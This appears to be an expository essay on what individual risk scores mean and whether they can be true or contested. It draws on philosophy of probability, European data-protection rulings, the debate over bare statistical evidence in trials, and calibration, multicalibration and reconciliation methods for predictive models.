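Suppose a lender has 100 applicants, each with a forecast of 0.6 for repaying. It gains 200 euros on each loan that is repaid and loses 250 on each default. The predicted profit per loan is 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 250, or 20 euros, which is 2,000 euros for all 100. If the forecasts are calibrated, exactly 60 applicants repay, and whichever 60 they are, the lender makes 60 × 200 − 40 × 250, which is also 2,000 euros.

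The equal-utility condition is essential. Suppose 50 of the loans are ten times larger, with gains of 2,000 euros and losses of 2,500. The predicted total is now 11,000 euros. If 60 applicants repay, 40 with small loans and 20 with large ones, the lender loses 29,500 euros. The forecasts were calibrated for the 100 applicants together but not for the 50 large loans. Höltgen also shows that approximate calibration gives approximately correct totals.

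The result holds only if the forecasts are calibrated, and nobody can be sure of that beforehand. A good record gives some reason to expect calibration. If a method's forecasts are too high by 0.2 on average across a population, fewer than 0.4 percent of the possible samples of 500 people would show an average error below 0.05. But a good record helps only if the past cases resemble a fair sample of future cases.

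The result also gives little guidance on a single grave decision. Höltgen concedes that for a choice like Jolie's, the set is too small to hope for calibration. He suggests evaluating policies rather than single actions, and being more cautious when no other cases will make up for a bad result. A lender can be indifferent about which 60 people repay, but Cain and someone deciding whether to have a mastectomy are not in that position.

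Louis Vervoort would go further and not call Cain's number a probability. *A unified interpretation of probability* (Vervoort 2026) defines probability only for events that can recur in similar conditions and whose frequencies stabilise. He thinks "likelihood" is a better word than "probability" in phrases like "the probability that person X will do Y", because such talk need not follow the mathematical rules. Ramsey allowed that statisticians and logicians might use "probability" for different things. If they do, part of this dispute is about a word, but the parole board still has to decide how to use the number.

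### Knowing that something is 40 percent likely

The philosopher Sarah Moss agrees that "Cain is 70 percent likely to be violent" does not describe a chance, a frequency or anybody's state of mind. But she thinks people can believe, assert and even know it.

Philosophers often treat the content of a belief as the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, in which the belief is true. Moss replaces the worlds with probability spaces, each of which assigns probabilities to the relevant possibilities. The content of "Cain will probably be violent" is the set of probability spaces that give his being violent a high probability, and you believe it if your own credences belong to that set. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Probabilistic Knowledge* explains that this mathematics is only a theorist's device, which believers don't need to understand.

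Moss told Marshall, in *Saving Wittgenstein Credence Knowledge and Semantics*, that a credence of 0.4 that Jones smokes can be knowledge just as a full belief can. Moss (2013), in *Epistemology Formalized*, argues that such knowledge is factive, which means that a person can know a probabilistic content only if it is true. So she does not deny these contents a truth value, even though they don't describe the world in the ordinary way, and here she disagrees with de Finetti.

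Knowing a probability also requires more than a justified credence. MacFarlane (2019), in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, summarises Moss's treatment of the rodeo example, in a version where 60 percent of the audience climbed the fence. The statistics justify a credence of 0.6 that a spectator called Elwood climbed it. But the organisers do not know that he is 60 percent likely to have climbed it, because they cannot rule out that he is an exception. A risk score based only on group statistics might fall short of knowledge in the same way.

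### When one assessor says 0.2 and another says 0.7

Suppose one assessor gives Cain a score of 0.2 and another gives him 0.7. They seem to contradict each other, which is hard to explain if neither score can be false. It would be even harder to explain if each assessor were only describing their own confidence, because then both could be right, like two people who say "I'm hungry" and "I'm not".

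De Finetti can reply that the two assessors disagree about what to do, even though they are not giving contradictory descriptions of Cain. A ticket that pays 100 euros if Cain is violent within two years is worth 70 euros to the second assessor and 20 to the first. If the second buys it from the first for 45 euros, each expects to gain 25, and one of them will lose money. Similarly, a board that has to release Cain or keep him in prison may be unable to act on both numbers.

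Often the assessors know different things. Perhaps one has read the prison file and the other has interviewed Cain. Dawid points out that several people can each give you an expert assignment, meaning the probability you should adopt if it is all you learn. If you learn both numbers, no simple rule combines them, because the answer depends on how much of their information overlaps. There is no special reason to adopt the average, 0.45. Even if both assessors had said 0.7, your credence might need to be different, since two separate bodies of evidence pointing the same way can be stronger together than either is alone.

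If the assessors share all their information and still differ, de Finetti has no further way to say that one of them is wrong. Moss does, because no probability assignment gives the same event both 0.2 and 0.7, so the two contents are inconsistent and at most one can be true. But it is hard to say which. MacFarlane illustrates the difficulty with a fair coin that has already landed unseen. I seem to know that it is 0.5 likely to have landed heads. When I look, I will know either that it certainly landed heads or that it certainly landed tails, and both are inconsistent with 0.5. Since only truths can be known, I cannot consistently claim to know the first now and expect to know one of the others later.

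In Cain's case, this means that if he commits a violent act, everybody who knows about it should be certain that he did, and that certainty is inconsistent with a score of 0.2, 0.7 or even 0.99. Looking back, we would have to call all of those scores false. This resembles the rejected demand that a forecast match the outcome exactly. MacFarlane avoids this result by making truth relative to the information of whoever assesses the claim, so 0.7 can be true relative to what the board knew and false relative to what we know now. Moss rejects this relativism. It would also make "the score was true" incomplete until we say relative to whose information.

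For scores that come from models, Höltgen's account seems to handle the conflict best. The numbers 0.2 and 0.7 can both be correct outputs of different methods, just as two insurers may get different probabilities for the same description of a man because they use different mortality tables. The board can then usefully ask which method is likely to be calibrated for the people and decisions that concern it. That question has an answer, at least in principle, though the answer would describe the methods rather than Cain.

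### Contesting a score that cannot be false

The second, practical objection is that if scores cannot be false, an agency could answer every complaint by saying that the number was only its estimate. The problem arises in European data protection law because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including a score. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, given the purpose for which an organisation uses them. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own.

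If a credit agency has recorded a debt that a woman never owed, the record is false and she can have it corrected. It is harder to say whether a score is false. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that the right to rectification applies to a person's score as well as to the data used to calculate it. But their example shows that this may change little. A surgery's computer puts a man in the group most likely to get heart disease. That profile is not necessarily inaccurate even if he never gets the disease, because it means only that he is more likely to. He may still add a statement, based for instance on a better model that uses more information about him.

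The UK Information Commissioner's Office distinguishes the accuracy of personal data from "statistical accuracy", which is how often a system gets the right answer. Its guidance on AI does not require a system to be right every time. Organisations should label outputs as "statistically informed guesses", and record when the inputs were wrong or a flaw in the system may have affected the result. The guidance also says that a prediction is not inaccurate if the organisation intends it as a score and not as a statement of fact, and that the right to rectification then does not apply. This is close to the view that a score has no truth value. It also gives organisations a reason to call every prediction a score, even when they use it much like a fact, as a lender does when it turns down everyone below a threshold.

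In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an accountancy exam, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, even though they are opinions. The candidate cannot use the right to rectification to change wrong answers, because the answers accurately show what he knew. But the data would be inaccurate if somebody had mixed up two candidates' scripts, or if the comments did not record what the examiner thought. By analogy, a score can be wrong because it belongs to somebody else, or because it is not the number that the method gives for that person's data.

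Two later rulings concern credit scores. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German bank had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR prohibits such decisions with some exceptions, and even then the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The company could not meet this requirement by handing over a complicated formula, but it might do so by explaining how far different data would have changed the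 result.

Neither ruling required anyone to show that the score was false of the applicant. She could challenge the data behind it and the decision that followed, but she has a weaker case if the problem lies in the method. The GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, call for appropriate statistical procedures and for measures to correct the causes of inaccuracies, but Article 16 doesn't clearly give an individual the right to have a model rebuilt.

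Legal scholars have proposed ways to close this gap. In *Opinions Can Be Incorrect (In Our Opinion)!* (2020), Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the accuracy principle already applies to opinions, and should. In 2019, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences", which would require organisations to show in advance that their data are an acceptable basis for a risky inference and that their methods are reliable. People could then challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards.

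Someone who holds the judgement view can accept all these remedies. Dawid would let a prisoner appeal on the ground that an assessor ignored relevant information about his case, though he thinks the prisoner would have to make a good argument for this. The view is hardest to accept for a prisoner who has no such argument. His file is correct and the method has a good record, but he insists that 0.7 is not his risk. On this view, there is nothing for him to be right about until he is released and the two years have passed.

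## Whether statistics about similar people are evidence about this person

The prisoner who insists that 0.7 is not his risk may also object that the number is about other men, and that showing something is true of many people like him is different from showing it is true of him. Lawyers and philosophers have argued about this objection for decades, usually in the context of trials, where the question is what somebody has done. They call evidence "naked" or "bare" statistical evidence when only a group frequency links the defendant to the act.

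### Prison Yard and Blue Bus

In a hypothetical case that goes back to Charles Nesson in 1979, 99 of the 100 prisoners in an exercise yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which one did not. Prosecutors charge Jones, who was in the yard. The probability that he took part is 0.99, but most scholars who discuss the case think a court should not convict him.

Now suppose a single prisoner attacked the guard, and an eyewitness who is right 85 percent of the time in such conditions names Jones. Many of the same people would accept a conviction. In *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*, Bolinger describes a similar pair of cases and calls the combined judgements puzzling. If courts convicted 100 people on evidence like that from the yard, about one would be innocent, compared with about 15 if they relied on such witnesses.

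The Blue Bus case is the civil version. A bus injures a pedestrian, and nobody knows which company owned it. Blue Bus runs 90 percent of the buses in the area and Red Bus runs the rest. A civil court only has to find that a claim is more likely true than not, so 90 percent seems ample, but most people are reluctant to make Blue Bus pay.

The example simplifies a real lawsuit, *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945). According to Steele and Colyvan's *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes* (2023), Betty Smith had a damaging encounter with a bus she could not describe. She sued the only company that officially ran buses on that street. The trial court kept the case from the jury, and the highest court in Massachusetts agreed that her evidence was insufficient. Krauss's *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* cites an account of the ruling that says a rational prediction was not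 enough without an "actual belief" in the company's liability.

In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells tested how mock jurors react to bare statistics. Adams (2023), in *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security*, reports that in these and later experiments, large majorities refused to find a company liable on a bare statistic, though they were willing to rely on an eyewitness. People refuse even when they think the evidence is good enough to believe that the defendant did it. Adams concludes that the objection is moral, because people feel that a finding on such evidence would wrong the defendant. Steele and Colyvan are less sure what the experiments measured, because a story about a witness who saw a blue bus makes blue buses more prominent in the reader's mind, and readers may also refuse to believe that nobody could check a timetable.

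Each company's share of accidents is evidence about which company's bus was in a particular accident. Suppose there are 1,000 accidents, 900 involving one company's blue buses and 100 involving another's red buses, and a witness who identifies either colour correctly 85 percent of the time sees each of them. She calls 85 of the red buses red, but she also calls 135 of the blue buses red. A court that ignored the shares and trusted her whenever she said "red" would blame the wrong company in 135 of those 220 cases, or 61 percent.

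### What bare statistics might lack

Most explanations of the reluctance to convict on statistics alone are based on something that eyewitness testimony has and statistics lack. These explanations matter to whether a prediction is true only if lacking that feature would make the claim about Jones untrue, rather than just a poor basis for convicting him.

In 1986 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed that such statistics lack a causal link to the event in question. A blue bus that hits somebody can cause a witness to report a blue bus, but the accident did not cause the company's 90 percent share. Without such a link, she thought, a court that reaches the right answer does so by luck. But Jones's conduct did help to cause the statistic in Prison Yard. If he joined the attack, there would have been 98 attackers without him instead of 99.

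Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023) point out in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* that a judge cannot tell whether testimony passes Thomson's test without already knowing whether it is true. If a witness mistakenly reports a blue bus when none was there, the testimony has no causal link to one. Predictions raise a further problem, because a future crime cannot cause evidence today. But Thomson asked only for an "appropriate" causal connection, which might include a common cause, such as a drug habit that led to a man's past arrests and will lead to his next one. His arrest record would then be evidence about him in particular, even when a computer processes it.

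David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) ask instead whether a belief is "sensitive", meaning that we would most probably not have held it if it had been false. If Jones had been the one who held back, we would have had the same statistic against him, but an eyewitness would probably not have named him. The philosopher Lewis Ross explains in *Recent work on the proof paradox* that this test has a problem, because no false verdict can be sensitive. If a court believes several honest and convincing witnesses who all happen to be mistaken, it seems to have judged properly, but its verdict fails the test.

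Enoch, Spectre and Fisher do not think that courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They would rather their children live under a legal system that convicts fewer innocent people than under one that convicts only on evidence that meets some philosophical standard for knowledge. They object to bare statistics because of incentives, since a prisoner who expects to be convicted just for being in the yard during an attack has less reason to stay out of it. Ross replies that this reason covers only some cases. A man whom the police trace through DNA could have avoided conviction by not committing the crime, and a bus company could protect itself by tracking its buses with GPS.

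Martin Smith's account handles honest mistakes better. On his view, evidence gives a claim "normic support" if, given that evidence, the claim's being false would need more explanation than its being true. If a witness says she saw a blue bus and there was none, there must be an explanation, such as a hallucination or a red bus painted blue. If Blue Bus runs 90 percent of the buses and a red one caused the accident, no such explanation is needed. A mistaken witness's testimony can still provide normic support, so a court can be justified in reaching a false verdict.

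DNA evidence is the hardest case for Smith. In 2004 investigators compared DNA from a 1972 rape and murder in San Francisco with 338,000 profiles in California's offender database and found one match, John Puckett. Lawyers call this a cold hit, because the search produced the suspect. An expert put the chance that a random person would match at 1 in 1.1 million. The jury also heard that Puckett lived in the area in 1972 and had a 1977 conviction for sexual assault, and it convicted him. A coincidental match, like a lottery win, needs no special explanation, so Smith's standard would rule out convictions on a cold hit alone. Smith grants that some will see this as a reason to reject the standard. Schmidt and colleagues, who accept his account, argue that a DNA match can sometimes give normic support.

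Sarah Moss thinks that we can know probabilistic contents and that legal proof requires such knowledge. In a civil trial, the jurors would have to know that the defendant is probably liable. In Prison Yard, as in the rodeo case, the statistic gives no such knowledge, because Jones might be the exception. Her account covers civil cases more easily than theories that require a court to fully believe in the defendant's guilt before blaming him. But Krauss finds no recognised right to a verdict based on knowledge. The standard instructions he quotes from several American federal courts tell civil jurors to ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and do not require them to know anything.

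None of these four accounts implies that the claim against Jones is untrue. If prosecutors brought the same claim against every prisoner in the yard, it would be true of 99 of them, even though the evidence would lack sensitivity, normic support and a causal link to each prisoner, and jurors would not know the claim to be true. Moss's account is the most closely tied to truth, because only truths can be known. But a claim can be true without jurors knowing it, including the claim that Jones is probably guilty.

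Steele and Colyvan argue that the problem lies in the probability itself. A statistic supports a conclusion only if the model behind it is sound and applies to the case, and a court that accepts the figure without question ignores the chance that the model fails on either count. In Smith's lawsuit, other companies' buses might have used the street at certain hours or had more accidents. In Puckett's case, investigators might have contaminated the sample. Steele and Colyvan call this doubt "meta-uncertainty" and include it in the calculation instead of treating it as a separate defect.

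Some invented figures show how much the possibility of contamination or laboratory error can matter. Suppose the San Francisco killer was equally likely to have been any of 1.1 million men. About one innocent man among them would match by coincidence, so the match alone makes the probability of Puckett's guilt about 50 percent, or slightly more once we exclude the other men in the database. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance that contamination or a laboratory mistake would produce a match with an innocent man. The match is then only about 92,000 times as likely if Puckett was guilty as if he was innocent, rather than 1.1 million times, and the probability of his guilt falls to about 8 percent.

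On this account, the statistic has misled us about how likely the claim is to be true. None of the other accounts implies this. Steele and Colyvan accept that the same doubt affects every kind of evidence, but they think it is worse for naked statistics because a precise figure makes it easy to miss and no independent evidence compensates for it. Their explanation works less well for Prison Yard, where the story leaves no room for a faulty model and many people still refuse to convict. They suspect that people are reacting to the unfairness of punishing one prisoner when all 100 are equally likely to be guilty. They report no strong intuition against convicting all 100.

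### Statistics that courts already accept

Bolinger separates two steps in the use of statistics. Researchers first use a sample to estimate how common a trait is in a population. Someone then adopts that frequency as their confidence that a particular member has the trait. Critics of naked statistics usually accept the first step and object to the second, which Bolinger calls actuarial inference. Every risk score based on group frequencies involves this inference.

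Eyewitness evidence depends on generalisations too. If a witness describes the height, hair colour and car of a man who drove off, her report is evidence about the defendant only if few other people fit that description. The figure of 85 percent is itself a frequency, taken from other occasions when witnesses gave evidence in similar conditions. A court that relies on it treats the witness as a member of a group, much as it would treat Jones if it convicted him on the yard statistic.

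A rule that allowed convictions on the yard statistic would put everyone who happened to be in the yard at risk of conviction, whatever they did. Bolinger argues that this added risk raises the stakes of a mistake, so a court needs more support before it stops inquiring and treats the matter as settled. On her view, the same probability can be enough in one case and too little in another, even though it supports the claim equally well in both.

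Courts also accept statistics more often than the examples suggest. Krauss notes that American appeal courts have uniformly rejected defendants' argument that a cold hit only places them in a class of suspects. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court allowed workers at a meat plant to use average times for putting on protective gear to show that their employer had underpaid them.

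Refusing statistics can also be unjust to the person who was harmed. In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, Ross describes labourers who had breathed asbestos dust under several employers and later developed mesothelioma, an often fatal disease. According to a medical theory popular at the time, a single fibre could cause it, so one employer might have been solely responsible, but nobody could show which. Under the usual rule, every claim would have failed because the workers had changed jobs. Starting with *Fairchild v. Glenhaven* in 2002, British courts made exceptions that let them hold employers responsible based on evidence about risk. Ross limits his argument to civil law, where the defendant doesn't face punishment.

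Some American courts have found another solution for people harmed by a drug that several firms made. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let the victims recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. To apply this to buses, suppose blue buses injure 90 people and red buses injure 10, and nobody can tell which company's bus hit whom. If courts refuse the statistic, none of the 100 gets anything. If they accept it as proof, Blue Bus pays for all 100. If each company pays its share of every claim, Blue Bus pays the equivalent of 90 claims and Red Bus the equivalent of 10, which matches the harm each caused. An order that Blue Bus pay 90 percent of a pedestrian's damages also does not assert that a blue bus hit that pedestrian, so the order is not false if a red bus did.

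Requiring individual evidence can also harm defendants. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a man sentenced to death in Georgia presented a study showing that people who killed white victims were far more likely to receive that sentence than people who killed black victims. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the study, even if sound, did not show that anyone had discriminated against him.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

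The same dispute arose over risk scores in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A Wisconsin judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, partly because COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a person's criminal record and an interview, rated him at high risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to an individualised sentence, because the program had estimated the risk of people like him and applied it to him.

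The state's Supreme Court largely agreed with his description. In an opinion that Schmidt and colleagues quote, it wrote that COMPAS "does not predict the specific likelihood that an individual offender will re-offend" and instead compares the offender with a similar group. This is the frequency view of what a score means. But the court upheld the sentence because the judge had also relied on information about Loomis himself.

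Schmidt and colleagues think that a severe sentence needs evidence that the particular offender will reoffend. They apply Smith's test of whether we would need an explanation if the prediction turned out to be wrong. Suppose a convict's mother, who is close to him, says that he has been using harder drugs and getting into more trouble for years. If he then stopped committing crimes, we would look for an explanation, such as a religious conversion or a new relationship. We would not need an explanation if a man with a high COMPAS score stayed out of trouble. Schmidt and colleagues concede that individual evidence need not be reliable. In Burgess's parole study, for example, the two psychiatrists did no better than a simple count. The mother's prediction also depends on a generalisation about how people in such a decline usually behave.

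A more basic difficulty is that Schmidt and colleagues describe the sentencing court's question as how likely the convict is to reoffend, but Smith's test, as they apply it, asks whether the evidence supports the claim that he will. A court could correctly find that a man has a 40 percent risk while having no good reason to think that he will reoffend. Bail hearings make this clearer because they fall on the "will probably" side of Haack's distinction, where the thing to be proved is itself a probability. They therefore have no gap like the one between a 99 percent frequency and what Jones did in the yard.

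The rate for the accused's group may be a poor guide to his risk because it leaves out something relevant about him, such as heavy drinking. But a judge's impression of him could also leave out something relevant.

### Predictions that decide who gets what

Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, extends the objection from punishment to the allocation of goods. He starts from the idea that some property makes a person deserve a resource. If a bank thinks that people with full-time jobs should get loans, then the job is the property that counts, even if the bank loses its files and has to predict who has one. Holm argues that whoever allocates the resource must be justified in believing that the person has the property, and that bare statistics cannot justify this belief. He concludes that an agency should not allocate resources by such predictions alone.

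Holm gives the example of a county that uses a model to screen reports of child mistreatment. The model gives a child called Hannah a score of 3 out of 10, meaning that three in ten children with similar records suffer mistreatment, and nobody visits her. Holm argues that the legitimacy of such a decision depends on more than accuracy, in response to the objection that a more accurate procedure would help more children. But he allows other values to outweigh his conclusion, and he finds it hard to accept that it would forbid automated screening for diabetic eye disease.

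Holm's argument seems weakest for decisions about whether to investigate. The county visits a home to find out whether a child is suffering mistreatment, so it cannot wait until it justifiably believes that she is. A three in ten chance looks like an excellent reason to visit Hannah. If it is wrong to leave her out, the threshold is probably too high, and the county could correct it by taking the statistic more seriously. The argument is stronger when the decision is final, as when a bank rejects an applicant and never learns whether he would have repaid.

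### The right to be treated as an individual

Loomis appeals to a right that is hard to define. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, argues that it cannot simply be a right to a personalised decision, because a model with many features can tailor a sentence more finely than broad legal categories do. Some philosophers understand it as a right to be presumed law-abiding until your own conduct shows otherwise. That would explain why it is wrong to convict Jones on the yard statistic, but it would not protect Loomis at sentencing, because he had already lost the presumption.

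For Jorgensen, the right to be treated as an individual is a right to a fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of the law. On her account, wrongdoing by some people does not justify imposing extra burdens on others who resemble them. She would let the criminal law use a feature as a predictor only if people can deliberately control it and can know that it counts, and only if any unavoidable burden brings greater benefits to the same people who bear it. A court therefore could not lengthen a sentence because a man grew up in an unstable family or lives in a high-crime neighbourhood. Jorgensen thinks these conditions exclude the most common uses of algorithms in bail decisions and in policing street crime, though some uses against white-collar crime might satisfy them.

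Jorgensen argues that officials need to worry about people manipulating a known predictor only if it has a weak connection with the conduct in question. If the police announce that they watch for large purchases of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can be used in bombs, people who avoid buying it also become less able to build a bomb.

She would object to longer sentences based on these scores even if everyone in a poor neighbourhood had a score that exactly matched the rate of reoffending there. But leaving out a feature that people cannot control can also burden them for what others do. Suppose that 60 percent of young convicts and 20 percent of older ones reoffend, and that the two groups are the same size. A model that is not allowed to use age gives them all a score of 0.4, and the older convicts then face longer sentences because young convicts reoffend more often.

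## Whether data can single out one correct score for each person

The model that ignored age gave both young and older convicts a score of 0.4. It was calibrated, but if 600 of 1,000 young convicts reoffend, their scores were too low on average. Drawing this conclusion doesn't require knowing any convict's true probability of reoffending, or even believing that such probabilities exist.

Outcomes can therefore refute the scores of a group, although they cannot refute a score of 0.4 for one convict. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked out how much outcomes can rule out. If outcomes ruled out all but one score for each person, people who believe in individual chances would have a good candidate for each person's chance, and people who deny that chances exist would still have a reason to prefer that score to any other.

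### Four tests for a weather forecaster

Dawid describes four tests, each stricter than the one before, for a forecaster who announces every evening the probability of rain the next day. The weakest, overall calibration, requires the average forecast over a long run of days to be close to the share of days on which it rained. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50 percent passes this test, and so does one who says 100 percent before each wet day and 0 percent before each dry one.

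Probability calibration is calibration in the usual sense. It requires that, for each probability of rain a forecaster gives, it rains on that fraction of the days given that forecast. The forecaster who always says 50 percent again meets the requirement, because it rained on half of those days.

In subset calibration, a tester may choose any set of days, as long as the choice does not depend on the weather. If the tester chooses the odd-numbered days, the constant forecaster's average prediction is still 50 percent, but it rained on all of those days or on none. The constant forecaster now fails, and the forecaster with the crystal ball passes.

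A set of days chosen without regard to the weather can miss other patterns. Suppose that it rains on 80 percent of the days after a wet day and 20 percent of the days after a dry day. About half the days in any set chosen in advance will then be wet, so a forecaster who always says 50 percent passes. Dawid's strictest test, information-based calibration, lets the tester choose days using everything the forecaster knew when making each forecast. The tester can then choose the days after a wet day, when it rained 80 percent of the time, and the constant forecast fails. To pass, forecasts have to match the frequency of rain in every set that a tester could select this way, such as Tuesdays after two wet days.

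Dawid judges forecasters by their own probabilities. He proves that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another must assign probability 1 to passing all four tests in the long run. If the forecaster fails one, an event has occurred to which those probabilities gave zero chance.

### Agreement in the limit

If two forecasters use the same information and both pass information-based calibration, the gap between their forecasts shrinks to zero as the days go on. If Anna's forecast were more than 0.1 higher than Ben's on infinitely many days, a tester with the same information could work out both forecasts and select exactly those days. Anna's average forecast on them would be more than 0.1 above Ben's, so the share of wet days could not match both, and at least one of them would fail.

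This theorem comes close to showing that data determine individual probabilities, but it doesn't settle any one person's score. If we apply it to an endless line of prisoners instead of days, an assessor could change Cain's score from 0.7 to 0.2, and a million other scores too, without failing any test, because finitely many changes don't affect long-run averages. The theorem also depends on the order in which we line up the prisoners, and prisoners, unlike days, have no natural order.

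Which scores pass also depends on what the assessor knows. If an assessor knows only which of the nine categories of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide each man is in, the only scores that pass give every man the reoffending rate of his category. An assessor who also knows about the men's drinking has to give different scores. Dawid shows that the two sets of scores are compatible, since among the men who score 0.4 from the first assessor, the second assessor's scores vary but average 0.4 in the long run. Scores between 0 and 1 can therefore pass when information is incomplete, even in a world where complete information would settle every outcome in advance.

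Finally, no method of calculation can guarantee forecasts that pass. For any fixed method, we can imagine a climate in which it rains on every day the method forecasts a chance of rain below 50 percent and stays dry on every other day, so the method's forecasts fail. Although the theorem shows that two sets of passing forecasts would agree in the end, it doesn't provide a way to find one.

### Multicalibration

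An agency with thousands of past cases can estimate the rate of an outcome only in fairly large groups. In 2018 Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a version of Dawid's idea that works under these conditions. A model is multicalibrated if it is calibrated, up to a small error, in each of a large collection of overlapping groups. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) describes the simple correction these methods use. When a model's average score in a group differs from the group's actual rate, the developer shifts every score in the group by the difference to match that rate.

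In the earlier example, 1,000 men on parole each start with a score of 0.40. Only 10 percent of the 500 men with jobs reoffend, so the developer lowers their scores by 0.30. This reduces the average squared error by the square of the correction times the group's share of the population, which is 0.09 × 0.5, or 0.045. Raising the scores of the 500 men without jobs by 0.30 reduces the error by another 0.045, so it falls from 0.24 to 0.15 in total.

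The developer next checks the 350 heavy drinkers. Of these, 311 reoffended, or 89 percent, but their average score is 0.61, so the developer adds 0.27 to each of their scores. Because 50 of the drinkers have jobs, this raises the average score for men with jobs from 0.10 to 0.13, and the developer has to correct that group again. The process must eventually end, because every correction above a minimum size, in a group above a minimum size, removes at least a fixed amount of squared error, and the error cannot fall below zero.

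If the developer corrects only the averages of these groups, the scores settle near the following values.

| Men | Number | Reoffended | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job, does not drink heavily | 450 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Job, drinks heavily | 50 | 82% | 0.62 |
| No job, does not drink heavily | 200 | 40% | 0.35 |
| No job, drinks heavily | 300 | 90% | 0.93 |

The average score now matches the reoffending rate among men with jobs, men without jobs, drinkers and non-drinkers, a property called multiaccuracy. The scores are still far from the reoffending rate for the 50 men who have a job and drink heavily. Checking for multicalibration would reveal this error, because it also compares scores with outcomes among people in each group who have the same score. Among men with jobs who scored 0.62, 82 percent reoffended.

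But models that are multicalibrated for the same groups can still differ. Suppose the only groups are men with jobs and men without. A model that gives 0.10 to every man with a job and 0.70 to every man without one is multicalibrated for these groups, and so is a model that gives each of the four rows in the table its actual rate. The first model gives a man who has a job and drinks heavily a score of 0.10, while the second gives him 0.82. Roth and colleagues note that perfect multicalibration for every possible group, including groups of one, would require the true individual probabilities. Achieving it from data would take many observations of every possible record, which is infeasible when records are detailed.

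### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

Dwork and colleagues judge predictions by a standard borrowed from cryptography, where a sequence of digits counts as random for practical purposes if no efficient computation can distinguish it from a truly random one. For each person, the evaluator uses the model's score to draw a simulated outcome, so that someone with a score of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of getting the outcome. The model passes if no test in a chosen collection can distinguish the simulated outcomes from the real ones. Each test takes a person and an outcome and returns 1 or 0, and the probability that it returns 1 must be the same for real and simulated outcomes to within a small margin ε. Dwork and colleagues call this property outcome indistinguishability.

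One such test might return 1 for smokers who died. If 12 percent of a hospital's real patients are smokers who died, but only 7 percent of the simulated patients are, the two rates differ by five percentage points, and the model fails if ε is 0.01.

The strength of the tests depends on what the tester may see. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board might receive only patients' files and their outcomes, which are either all real or all simulated. It might also see the program's score for each of those patients. With more access, it could ask the program to score any patient it liked, perhaps to see how changing one detail in a file affects the score. With full access, it could read the program's code.

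A board's tests amount roughly to a check for multiaccuracy if it sees only files and outcomes, and to a check for multicalibration if it also sees the scores. In both cases, a developer can always build a program that passes, and the program need not be much more complex than the tests, however complicated the causes of survival are. This no longer holds when the board can also query the program on inputs it chooses. Under a standard assumption in the theory of computation, there are cases in which every test is fast but no fast program passes them all. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk tools should at least be able to query the tool, because a record of its past predictions supports only weaker tests.

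On the chance view, scores could pass even the strictest tests and still not be true. If half of all patients were certain to survive and half certain to die, and no feasible computation could tell which were which, a program that gave everyone a score of 0.5 would pass. Dwork and colleagues accept that their methods can produce an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection can detect. On the judgement view, a score that passed all those tests would have no further error.

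### Why two models that disagree cannot both be right

Doctors have long had models that perform equally well but give the same patient very different scores. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, describes a 1995 study by Lemeshow and colleagues that applied two models for predicting death in intensive care, APACHE II and MPM II, to 11,320 patients. The models were similarly accurate, and their average scores differed by only 0.01. But for 19.8 percent of the patients, the two scores were more than 20 percentage points apart. One model used 12 risk factors and the other used 13, but they shared only three: coma, creatinine and blood oxygen level. Stern took such results to show that patients have no unique risk.

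However, by an argument from Roth and colleagues, data can show that at least one of the models is wrong. The 19.8 percent of patients whose scores differed by more than 20 points amount to about 2,240 people. Either APACHE II or MPM II must have given the higher score to at least 1,120 of them. In that group, the models' average scores are more than 20 points apart, because the same model always scored higher. The group has only one actual death rate, so at least one model's average must be more than 10 points away from it, and the hospital's records would show which.

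Roth and colleagues turn this into a procedure called Reconcile. Let ε be the gap at which two scores count as disagreeing, and let α be the share of people for whom the models disagree.

1. Divide the people on whom the models disagree according to which model scored them higher. The larger set contains at least α/2 of the population.
2. In that set, the models' averages differ by more than ε, so at least one average is off from the actual rate by ε/2 or more.
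3. Call the difference between the actual rate and that model's average Δ, and add Δ to the model's score for everyone in the set. For a person with score f and outcome y, the squared error falls by (f − y)² − (f + Δ − y)², which equals 2Δ(y − f) − Δ². The average of y − f in the set is Δ, so the average fall is 2Δ² − Δ², or Δ².
4. Across the whole population, the error falls by Δ² times the share of people in the set. This is at least (α/2) × (ε/2)², or αε²/8.
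5. Repeat until the models disagree on less than the share α that the two parties are willing to tolerate. This has to happen eventually, because squared error cannot fall below zero.

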